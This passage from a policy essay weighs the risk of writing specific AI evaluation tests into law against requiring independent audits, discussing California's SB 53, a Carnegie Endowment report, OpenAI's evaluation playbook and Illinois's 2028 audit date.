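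The third danger is that lawmakers fix standards too early. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that early rules may entrench methods that don't work, while late ones leave the public exposed. A law requiring the hacking test Cybench would already be nearly useless, because the best models now score about 93% on it. Companies may also shape the standards before regulators do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends methods for outside testing that the company hopes will inform such standards. OpenAI knows a lot about testing models, but it also has an interest in how hard the tests are.

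Ziosi and her co-authors think SB 53 takes a promising approach. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, then checks what they say. This should produce information that lawmakers can use to write better rules. They acknowledge that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better reporting of serious incidents. Until it has them, the state's ability to verify companies' claims will be limited.

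The danger of setting standards too early is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but it does little to weaken the case for requiring audits. A law can require that someone other than the company choose the auditor, that the auditor be able to interview any relevant employee, and that every redaction be visibly marked. Those rules would make sense whichever tests auditors used, so auditors could replace a test as soon as it no longer suited newer models.

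Illinois's date of 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, but at the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sevenfold between December 2026 and the start of 2028. Auditors can already do level 1 audits, so lawmakers could require them for the few largest developers sooner and move to level 2 as more auditors become available.
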